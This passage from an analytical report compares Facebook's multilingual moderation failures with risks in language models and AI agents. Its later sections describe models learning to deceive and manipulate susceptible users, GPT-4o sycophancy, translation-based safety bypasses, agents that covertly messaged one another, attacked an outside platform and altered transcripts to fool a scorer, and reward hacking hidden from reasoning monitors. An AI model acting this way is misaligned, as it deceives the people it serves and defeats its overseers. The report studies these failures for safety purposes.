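Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a ranked feed whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best possible feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality would end up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Those two don't fall below zero, because the square of a negative value would also use up attention.

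In the simulation, which starts from something like a chronological feed, total value rises at first, then falls as optimisation continues. Stopping early would keep some of the gain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation to reduce this kind of risk.

An unmonitored language fits some of these assumptions. Suppose the omitted attribute is the safety of people who use Facebook in Amharic. Without a classifier, the ranking formula counts their comments but doesn't account for whether those comments are threats. The attribute's lowest possible value includes mass killing. There are also trade-offs, because an inflammatory post takes a place in the feed that a calmer one could have had, and an engineer building an English classifier can't work on an Amharic one at the same time.

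Other assumptions of the theorem don't fit Facebook well. In the model, once the system is fully optimised, any improvement in safety reduces engagement, but Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero without losing activity. The model also assumes that the system can sacrifice one attribute while protecting another, whereas a change to shared ranking code can help both Amharic and English speakers. Engagement also depends partly on safety, since frightened users may leave and governments may block the site. And engineers keep changing the objective long before it is fully optimised. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect safety in an unmonitored language to get worse as optimisation gets stronger, but it doesn't let us estimate how much.

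One of the paper's remedies is for a person to keep updating the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can produce steady improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions. But the person has to see the state of the world before each update, and nobody does in an unmonitored language. Facebook also reacted much more slowly than rumours spread in Ethiopia.

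### The gap between the best- and worst-served languages

Sampling views in one language gives that language's harm rate, but measuring how much of the harm moderation catches takes more work. At a harm rate of 0.2%, reviewers would have to check about 100,000 random views to find 200 harmful ones for testing a classifier. Researchers therefore often use test sets of harmful and harmless cases that people have written or chosen in advance.

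Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, propose that the headline result of such tests be the gap between the best- and worst-served languages, measured separately for harmful cases missed and harmless cases flagged. Both measures are necessary because a filter that contains no words from a language flags nothing in that language, so its speakers appear to suffer no wrongful removals even though the filter misses every harmful case.

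However, subtracting the lowest error rate from the highest exaggerates the gap. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of cases in each of ten languages, and researchers test 100 cases per language. Chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of 3 points, and the highest and lowest of ten such rates are on average about three standard deviations apart. The researchers should therefore expect a gap of about 9 points even though the system serves every language equally well. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this for different numbers of languages and cases:

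| Cases per language | Expected gap, 2 languages | Expected gap, 10 languages | Expected gap, 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

Adding languages makes the problem worse, because each one is another chance for an unusually high or low result. A company that extended its tests from two languages to twenty could appear to have become less fair without changing its software.

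The *bootstrap*, a standard way to measure uncertainty, does not solve this. It repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the gap for each one to get a range. But the gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, so it can't be negative, and in the simulations the range never included zero when the true gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, ranges that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 64–76% of the time.

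Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results instead. Researchers pool the results from all languages, randomly reassign them while keeping the number of cases per language the same, and calculate the gap between languages. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a gap chance would produce. In a test of one moderation model on eleven languages, the gap in the share of harmless cases flagged was 11.2 points, but chance would have produced about 11.6, so ranking the languages on this measure would have been meaningless. The gap in the share of implicit hate missed was 68.6 points, compared with about 23.5 from chance.

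Many test cases come from the same template with a few words changed, so a system tends to get them all right or all wrong. The researchers therefore shuffled whole templates, because shuffling individual cases would have underestimated the gap that chance could produce. For implicit hate, the gap expected from chance was about 1.7 times as large as it would have been for independent cases.

If the usual error rate is 10%, researchers need about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 if it is 5 points higher. They need that many harmful cases and the same number of harmless ones, so testing 110 languages takes about 44,000 cases even at the smaller size. Sabadin and colleagues want native speakers to write or check these cases.

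All three researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, which makes software to detect harmful behaviour online, so they have an interest in their broader argument that moderation should be based on behaviour rather than vocabulary. The statistics don't depend on that argument, and anyone can repeat the simulations.

A company could also narrow the gap by letting the error rate rise in its best-served language, which is one reason to publish the worst-served language's own error rate, as Sabadin and colleagues recommend. The gap also doesn't show where people are in most danger. A language with a poor classifier and little incitement may need help less urgently than one with a mediocre classifier in a country at civil war. A company deciding where to send reviewers therefore needs to know each language's harm rate and have some measure of how severe the harm is.

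## How well automated safety systems work across languages

In March 2026 Meta announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its moderation. Meta (2026) says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier moderation covered about 80 languages. If the systems work well in all of those languages, they would fix much of what went wrong in Myanmar and Ethiopia. Facebook used to need labelled posts for each new classifier, but a large language model learns many languages at once from ordinary text, so it can try to apply a written rule even in a language with no labelled posts.

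But a system can cover a language and still perform poorly in it, and Meta's announcement gave no accuracy figures for any language. The 98% also counts people rather than languages, so someone who speaks both English and Tigrinya may count as covered even if the system fails in Tigrinya. The remaining 2% is more than 100 million people. The early successes Meta listed involved scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation and stolen accounts, not incitement. A system can detect signs of a stolen account, such as a login from a new place and a changed password, with little knowledge of Amharic.

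### Replacing human reviewers

By June 2026, language models had replaced people in handling about half of Meta's review requests. The company aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (2026). The 90% figure refers to review work, although the headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies it to staff. A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), adds that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year and that people usually still handled appeals.

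Meta said it would deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed current methods, and that people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to rely less on outside contractors such as Accenture. This could especially affect smaller markets, because contractors did much of Facebook's reviewing for the Arab world and Africa.

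A mediocre model probably improves moderation in a language with no reviewers and no classifier, since even a low-confidence score lets Facebook demote a post or send it to someone who can read it. But the same model could make moderation worse if it replaces a few good reviewers.

Civil society groups expect Meta's cuts to do harm. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an essay from APC, an international network of digital rights groups, notes that the company's 8,000 layoffs in May 2026 included staff who worked on platform integrity. It also cites a 2024 test in which Meta approved 14 of 22 advertisements attacking Muslims in English and four Indian languages. The test is a reason to doubt Meta's old system but provides little evidence about the new one.

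### Missed harm and wrongful removal

A moderation system can miss a harmful post or flag a harmless one, which may lead the platform to remove it wrongly. Researchers usually call a system's detection rate its *recall*. They often combine it with precision, the share of flagged posts that really are harmful, in a single score:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

*SingGuard* (2026) includes a test of Llama Guard 3, an open model from Meta that judges whether text is safe, on requests in many languages. About 96% of the requests it flagged were harmful, but it missed 42% of the harmful ones. On a second collection, which covers toxic text in several languages, 95% of what it flagged was toxic, but it missed 71% of the toxic text. Its F1 scores on the two collections were 72 and 45 out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged text that is harmful) and recall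 (the share of harmful text that is flagged), and is high only if both are high, so a system can't get a good score just by flagging very little.

A moderation system that can't tell hate from harmless speech in a language will both remove harmless posts and leave up hateful ones. For example, a filter that relies on the names of armed groups may delete a journalist's report about a bombing and leave up a threat that names no group. If a system can rank posts by how harmful they are, its operators can trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving the threshold for removal, so a community might suffer mainly from one kind.

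Arabic speakers on Facebook seem to have experienced both wrongful enforcement and inadequate protection. In an internal document that MPR News described in 2021, staff acknowledged that the company had wrongly enforced its counterterrorism rules in Arabic, which limited people's political speech. The company also had few or no reviewers for several Arabic dialects, which made it harder to recognise real threats in them.

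### Hate speech in African languages

Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) built *AfriHate*, a collection of hate speech datasets in fifteen African languages, from tweets posted between 2012 and 2023. They trained native speakers to label each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, because the usual websites for hiring annotators had nobody who spoke these languages. Some words also change meaning by region. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

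The researchers gave GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, 20 examples in each language. They also trained AfroXLMR-76L, a much smaller model designed for African languages, on labelled tweets in all fifteen languages. The table compares the two models' F1 scores for recognising hate in Ethiopia's four most widely spoken languages.

| Language | AfroXLMR-76L, trained on labelled tweets | GPT-4o, given 20 examples |
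|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 78 | 68 |
| Oromo | 80 | 73 |
| Somali | 33 | 45 |
| Tigrinya | 85 | 64 |

The small model did better than GPT-4o in ten of the fifteen languages. GPT-4o did better in the other five, including Yoruba, where the researchers had too few hateful tweets to train the small model well. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably score higher. Still, the results suggest that a general model is most useful where labelled posts are scarce, and that local labelling was worth the effort in most of these languages.

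Hate speech is hard to detect partly because people disagree about what counts as hate. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement between annotators was 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu but only 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya. A model can't be much more accurate than the labels used to judge it. The datasets are also mostly tweets that researchers found using keywords and lists of accounts, so they may miss hate that uses unusual words.

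Muhammad and colleagues wrote that nobody should use models built on their data for automated removal, and that native or near-native speakers should check the results. Meta is moving in the opposite direction, although it may have better data.

### Quoting hate in order to condemn it

A single score doesn't show which posts a model misunderstands, so Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) wrote short test cases for *SEAHateCheck* in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They also ran a similar set in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the form of English spoken in Singapore. Each case belongs to one of at least 22 types, such as a direct threat, an insult to a group without any slur, or a quotation of hate speech by someone who condemns it. The table gives F1 scores for three of the twelve models they tested. Llama 8B is a small open model from Meta, Gemma a somewhat larger one from Google,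 and o3 a reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 65 | 59 | 69 | 72 |
| Gemma | 80 | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| o3 | 89 | 83 | 80 | 88 |

Stronger models did better in all four languages, which supports Meta's general approach. Eight of the twelve models did worst in Tagalog, but the four strongest did worst in Thai. So testing a weak model may not show which language its successor will handle worst.

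Most models recognised explicit threats and slurs. They did worst on posts that quoted or mentioned hate to oppose it, and they also struggled with negated hate, such as a statement that a group does not deserve to suffer. Both kinds of post contain hateful words that the writer rejects. A platform using such a model might delete replies from people trying to calm things down. Facebook's ranking software reportedly misread the peace stickers in Myanmar in a similar way.

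The researchers gave nine open models further training on up to 5,000 labelled posts from each dataset, which raised some scores and lowered others. The score of Sealion, a Southeast Asian model, rose from 58 to 74 in Tagalog. Gemma's score fell from 77 to 65 in Mandarin, possibly because the test included disguised spellings that the training posts lacked. A company that retrains a shared model to help one language therefore needs to retest it in all the others.

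Real posts are probably harder for automated systems than the test cases used by Ng and colleagues. They kept only cases on which three native speakers agreed, translated most of them from English templates, and left out posts that mix languages, which are common in the region.

### Guard models and native speakers

In the past two years, developers have released *guard models*, language models trained to judge whether a request or an answer is safe. Companies use them to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. *PolyGuard* (2025) introduced one for 17 languages, along with 1.91 million training examples. Its developers reported that it matched or outperformed existing systems on many tests.

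Sabadin and colleagues used a more demanding standard, the accuracy of native speakers. In eleven languages, they tested five systems: a list of offensive words, an older toxicity classifier, PolyGuard, and small and large versions of Qwen3Guard, a guard model reported to cover 119 languages. The hateful test cases contained no slurs or explicit insults, and the harmless ones resembled hate, for instance because they quoted it or contained profanity.

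The researchers measured how often a system gives a randomly chosen hateful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the native speakers, who only labelled cases as hateful or not, they averaged accuracy on the two kinds of case. These are five of the eleven languages:

| Language | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
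|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the standard was unusually low because the native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful.

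The two larger guard models were much better than the small one in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters, as people often write it online. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard. This suggests that better models don't automatically help everyone, though three models are too few to establish a trend. PolyGuard's training data included both languages, so including a language in training isn't always enough. The older toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the hateful Hindi cases, compared with 77% for the large Qwen3Guard, so the difficulty isn't inherent in the language.

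Sabadin and colleagues' results are good evidence that PolyGuard protects Arabic speakers worse than English speakers, since it missed 16% of hateful cases in Arabic and under 1% in English. There is only weak evidence that it also wrongly flags Arabic more often. It flagged 69% of harmless cases in Arabic and 61% in English, but it flagged most harmless cases in every language, and by the researchers' own test the differences among languages were no larger than chance would produce. The researchers also say that PolyGuard makes both kinds of mistake most in Arabic, but it missed more hateful cases in Hindi, at 40%.

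The guard models may do better in practice than in this test, because developers built them to check conversations with chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. But results may be worse in other languages, since none of the eleven tested is truly low-resource, and a system that fails in Arabic is unlikely to do well in Tigrinya. The researchers' ties to the moderation company Tuteliq give them a reason to welcome poor results for other systems, but they used public test cases and released their results, so others can check them.

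Newer guard models still work better in some languages than in others. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), released in November, reports the best score so far on PolyGuard's benchmark of 29,053 chatbot answers in 17 languages. The model misses 4.6% of harmful answers in English but 22.2% in Hindi. The benchmark contains the same conversations in each language, so differences in subject matter can't explain the gap. The developers used the model's failures on this benchmark to create new training data, so its scores elsewhere may be lower.

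However, *IndicGuard* (2026) shows that developers who concentrate on a group of languages can nearly close the gap, at least on their own tests. The model was trained on English and ten Indian languages, and its average F1 score for judging answers was 88.4 in the Indian languages and 89.4 in English. The difficulty is getting companies to make the same effort for every language in which they operate.

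### Takedowns in 2026

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the move to AI moderation had been "a mess". According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they said the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they should leave up. The employees also said that users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams kept half or two-thirds of their people after staff cuts, but *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says some lost half or two-thirds. The employees are in a position to see such problems, but neither article gives error rates for any language.

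Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase suggests that wrongful removal is growing, but it's unclear by how much. People may also have become more likely to report takedowns to the group, and the counts don't show how many of the accounts had broken the rules.

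The best-known mistakes of the autumn involved widely spoken languages. Wallace reports that the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta's automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about Lula's opponent. The campaign also alleged that Meta had restricted some of Lula's posts. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement for about 90 minutes during a national day of action.

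A president can sue Meta, and a national movement can get its account restored the same afternoon. Meta told the Brazilian court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, while in the Human Rights Myanmar test, Facebook took a median of six and a half days to answer an appeal. Mistakes in Burmese may therefore be more common than mistakes in Portuguese and still attract much less attention.

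### What the 13% average leaves out

Meta replied to the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems "on average" made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. That could be a real improvement for most users and still hide a decline for some, as in this invented example:

| | Share of decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-served languages | 95% | 10% | 8% |
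| Other languages | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| **All languages** | **100%** | **10%** | **8.7%** |

The AI could make 13% fewer mistakes overall while making more than twice as many in the languages it handles poorly. Meta has not published the breakdown by language that would show whether this is happening.

The average also depends on whom the AI is compared with. If Meta compared it with contractors reading dialects they didn't know, outperforming them would be easy. Someone must also decide which answers were right, and in a language with few skilled reviewers, the judges may make the same mistakes as the contractors. Finally, the average combines missed mild insults with missed calls to burn a village. Error rates by language, with separate figures for missed incitement and wrongful removal, would resolve most of these questions.

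### Whether chatbots refuse harmful requests in every language

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. These safeguards used to be much weaker in some languages. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that harmful requests got past a leading model's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English, but 79% of the time when translated into low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to trick them.

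The best current models have largely closed this gap, at least on the test that Deng and colleagues used. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the test with 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in low-resource languages was within 1% of the rate in high-resource ones.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that the old pattern has reversed for some models. They gave 61 configurations of models from five companies 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages, ten times each. OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. Grok, from xAI, gave unsafe answers to 22% of requests in English and 12% in Bengali.

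A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in Grok and found that 2.2% of its answers reflected a failure to understand, too few to explain the difference. The figure of 22 configurations overstates how common the reversal is, because the researchers counted the same model several times with different settings, and 16 of the 22 were versions of Grok.

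Both results are encouraging, but they cover few of the world's languages. The test's three low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which each have tens of millions of speakers or more. It did not include Burmese or any Ethiopian language. The test is also public, so developers may have trained their models to handle requests like those in it.

Refusing a harmful request is easier than moderating a post. Someone who wants help making a bomb usually has to say so, in any language. But to recognise incitement in a post about "snakes", a moderator has to know that the word refers to a neighbouring group. A model could therefore refuse bomb requests equally well in English and Amharic and still miss incitement in Amharic.

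### Watching agents in African languages

Small differences in safety between languages matter more for AI agents, because an agent makes many decisions in one task. For example, if an agent acted unsafely in 1% of its steps in English and 2% in Swahili, and each step were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe action over 20 steps would be 18% in English and 33% in Swahili. A one-percentage-point gap on a test of single answers could therefore become a large gap in practice.

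A company might rely on a guard model to catch such actions, but the guard also has to understand the conversation. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UbuntuGuard* with conversations between a user and an AI agent. They started from questions written by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, lawyers and religious leaders. Language models turned the questions into rules for the agent and into conversations in which the agent followed or broke those rules. The researchers translated everything into ten African languages with Google Translate and tested how well 15 models detected the violations. The table gives F1 scores for five of the models.

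| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| CultureGuard | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98 | 83 | 81 |

PolyGuard has almost no performance gap between languages only because it does badly in all of them. DeepSeek-3.1, a large general model, has a gap of 15 to 18 points but is still much more useful than PolyGuard in the African languages. gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI, worked better with English rules than with translated ones. The effect was larger in its 120B version, which scored 81 with English rules and 52 with translated rules. A company that translates its rules for local users could therefore weaken its own monitoring.

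Some of the drop may come from poor translation rather than the models. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded the worst translations, and native speakers of four languages checked samples. They excluded an eleventh language, Tumbuka, spoken in Malawi, because its translated conversations averaged 0.4 out of 100 for quality. A company that machine-translates its safety tests would have no usable test in Tumbuka, even if its agent answered people who wrote in it.

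## Language models and agents: what carries over from the platform cases

A chatbot trained on its users' approval closely resembles a feed ranked for engagement. In both cases a company counts something users do, treats it as a sign of satisfaction, and adjusts the system to get more of it. OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT this way in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days.

### The thumbs-up button

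OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. The model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights of likes and comments shape a feed, though OpenAI did not say what the weights were.

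The April update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal. That signal had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

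Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. The company launched the model because of the users' response, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

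OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered. Its account therefore suggests that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, but not that they were the sole cause. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Users can rate an answer seconds after reading it, long before they find out whether the advice was good.

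OpenAI tested the model partly on what it had trained the model to increase, as Facebook did when it used MSI to judge fixes to its feed. The trial with users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and a model trained to get more thumbs-up was likely to do well on that measure.

OpenAI corrected its mistake far faster than Facebook did, probably in part because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, where staff and a huge number of users could recognise it. A fault that affected only a few users would have been much harder to notice. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems like the one it corrected, even when trials with users look good.

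### Manipulating 2% of users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how such a fault could arise. The researchers started with a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the first model's answers. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

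In one scenario, a user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to encourage them because they gave encouragement good ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

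The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy clients susceptible, as little as 2%. These clients' background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The other clients rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible clients and behave appropriately with the rest.

Here the neglected group would be a kind of person, the susceptible client. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would see two such clients on average, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. Tests that included no such clients would miss the manipulation, however large the test set was. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training.

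Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the manipulation only a little but improved the model's test scores, which could have given developers false confidence. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The simulation made targeting easier than usual, since real users don't come with notes that hint at their weaknesses. But a chatbot's memory of past conversations may contain similar hints, and OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Williams and colleagues also note that recommender systems already learn through repeated deployment and retraining, and that similar commercial incentives could lead companies to train language models this way too.

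### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. In the social media version, a model wrote pairs of posts about a news article, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. The model then trained on the posts that most readers preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

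With the second method, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5% of comparisons. Its rate of disinformation, such as inflating the number of deaths in an article, rose by 188.6%. That figure appears in the paper's abstract, but it describes only one model and one method:

| Model | Disinformation before training | Trained on readers' choices | Also trained on readers' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
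| Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

When Llama was trained for engagement, its posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, though still more than Qwen's. Such training therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, but across social media posts, sales pitches and election messages, 18 of the 20 measurements of harmful content rose.

The audiences were also language models, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about people. In a check on sales pitches, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests that training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but not that the false claims were the reason.

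Most of Qwen's posts remained free of disinformation after training. Someone who read ten of them would have about a 61% chance of finding no disinformation. El and Zou add that posts containing disinformation usually harm the public, while the organisation using the model benefits from the extra attention.

### Messages that only agents received

On Facebook, oversight was thinnest in particular languages and countries. With AI agents, it may be thinnest in tasks whose records are too long for anyone to read, in models that only the developer uses, or in messages between agents. All three conditions were present in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

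For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how to fool the automated scorer.

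About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Unlike Facebook, the model had no outside users who could complain, and the messages had no human recipients, so nobody outside OpenAI could report anything until the agents reached someone else's computers.

The length of the tasks was another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A person would need 150 hours to read three million tokens, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

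OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the company's safeguards, so we can't tell from their report whether staff missed warnings or saw them and failed to act. The distinction matters because Facebook often had warnings, and its problem was how it responded to them.

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and some also developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. The investigators found such alterations in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler alterations.

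### Shortcuts the model stopped mentioning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes how an automated monitor can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour, so that the company can block the action or investigate. The ranking systems in the platform cases produced scores without any written reasoning.

This kind of monitoring works only if training doesn't teach the model to leave things out. In October 2026, Google described a case where training did this. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes.

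Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

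If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| **All shortcuts** | **100** | **126** |

Someone who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts fell by about 10% when they had risen by a quarter. Counting the words associated with shortcuts would have been even more misleading. The same kind of error would occur for a language in which hate speech rises while the detection rate falls.

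The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that penalising the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them. Google gave the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Avoiding that mistake may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced earlier experiments with open models, using a different penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The model still learned to take shortcuts, but its reasoning presented its work as a proper solution. When Williams and colleagues gave their manipulative models a private space to reason, the models mostly wrote justifications for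 the behaviour that training had rewarded.

### Teams that check less than one agent

A company could divide a long task among several agents, hoping that they would catch each other's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five versions of Anthropic's Claude. In each team, a manager agent split the work among eight programmer agents.

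One task was to build a small news recommender, similar to the feeds in the platform cases, that chose 50 articles from a pool of 90, half of which were misinformation. The agents' goals were to keep misinformation to at most 5% of the selection and to reach at least five million views. The view goal was impossible, since even the 50 most viewed articles had only about 4.3 million views in total, and 72% of those articles were misinformation. The agents had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

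Teams chose more misinformation than single agents did. The gap was 3 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and 12 to 17 points for the other four.

The second task was to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Again the agents had to balance safety (catching at least 95% of cases) against cost. This time Mythos Preview had the largest gap, with software built by its teams catching 59 percentage points fewer cases than software built by a single agent. For the two least affected models, the gaps were about 1 and 5 points. A small gap on one task is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on the next, and a more capable model isn't necessarily safer in a team.

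On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover a problem, they were less likely to try to fix it. Single agents had a 24-point advantage across the five models. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it reduced that advantage to 4 points. On the recommender task, these differences consistently explained the advantage for only one model.

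Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat had mixed results. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

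The experiment used only Claude models, and its goals conflicted by design. Srinivasan and colleagues also treated the single agent's choice as the right one, although someone paying for the software might balance cost and safety differently. Even so, the failure resembles Facebook's in Ethiopia, where its trusted partners could recognise a dangerous post but had no authority to remove it.

### Do the three premises hold?

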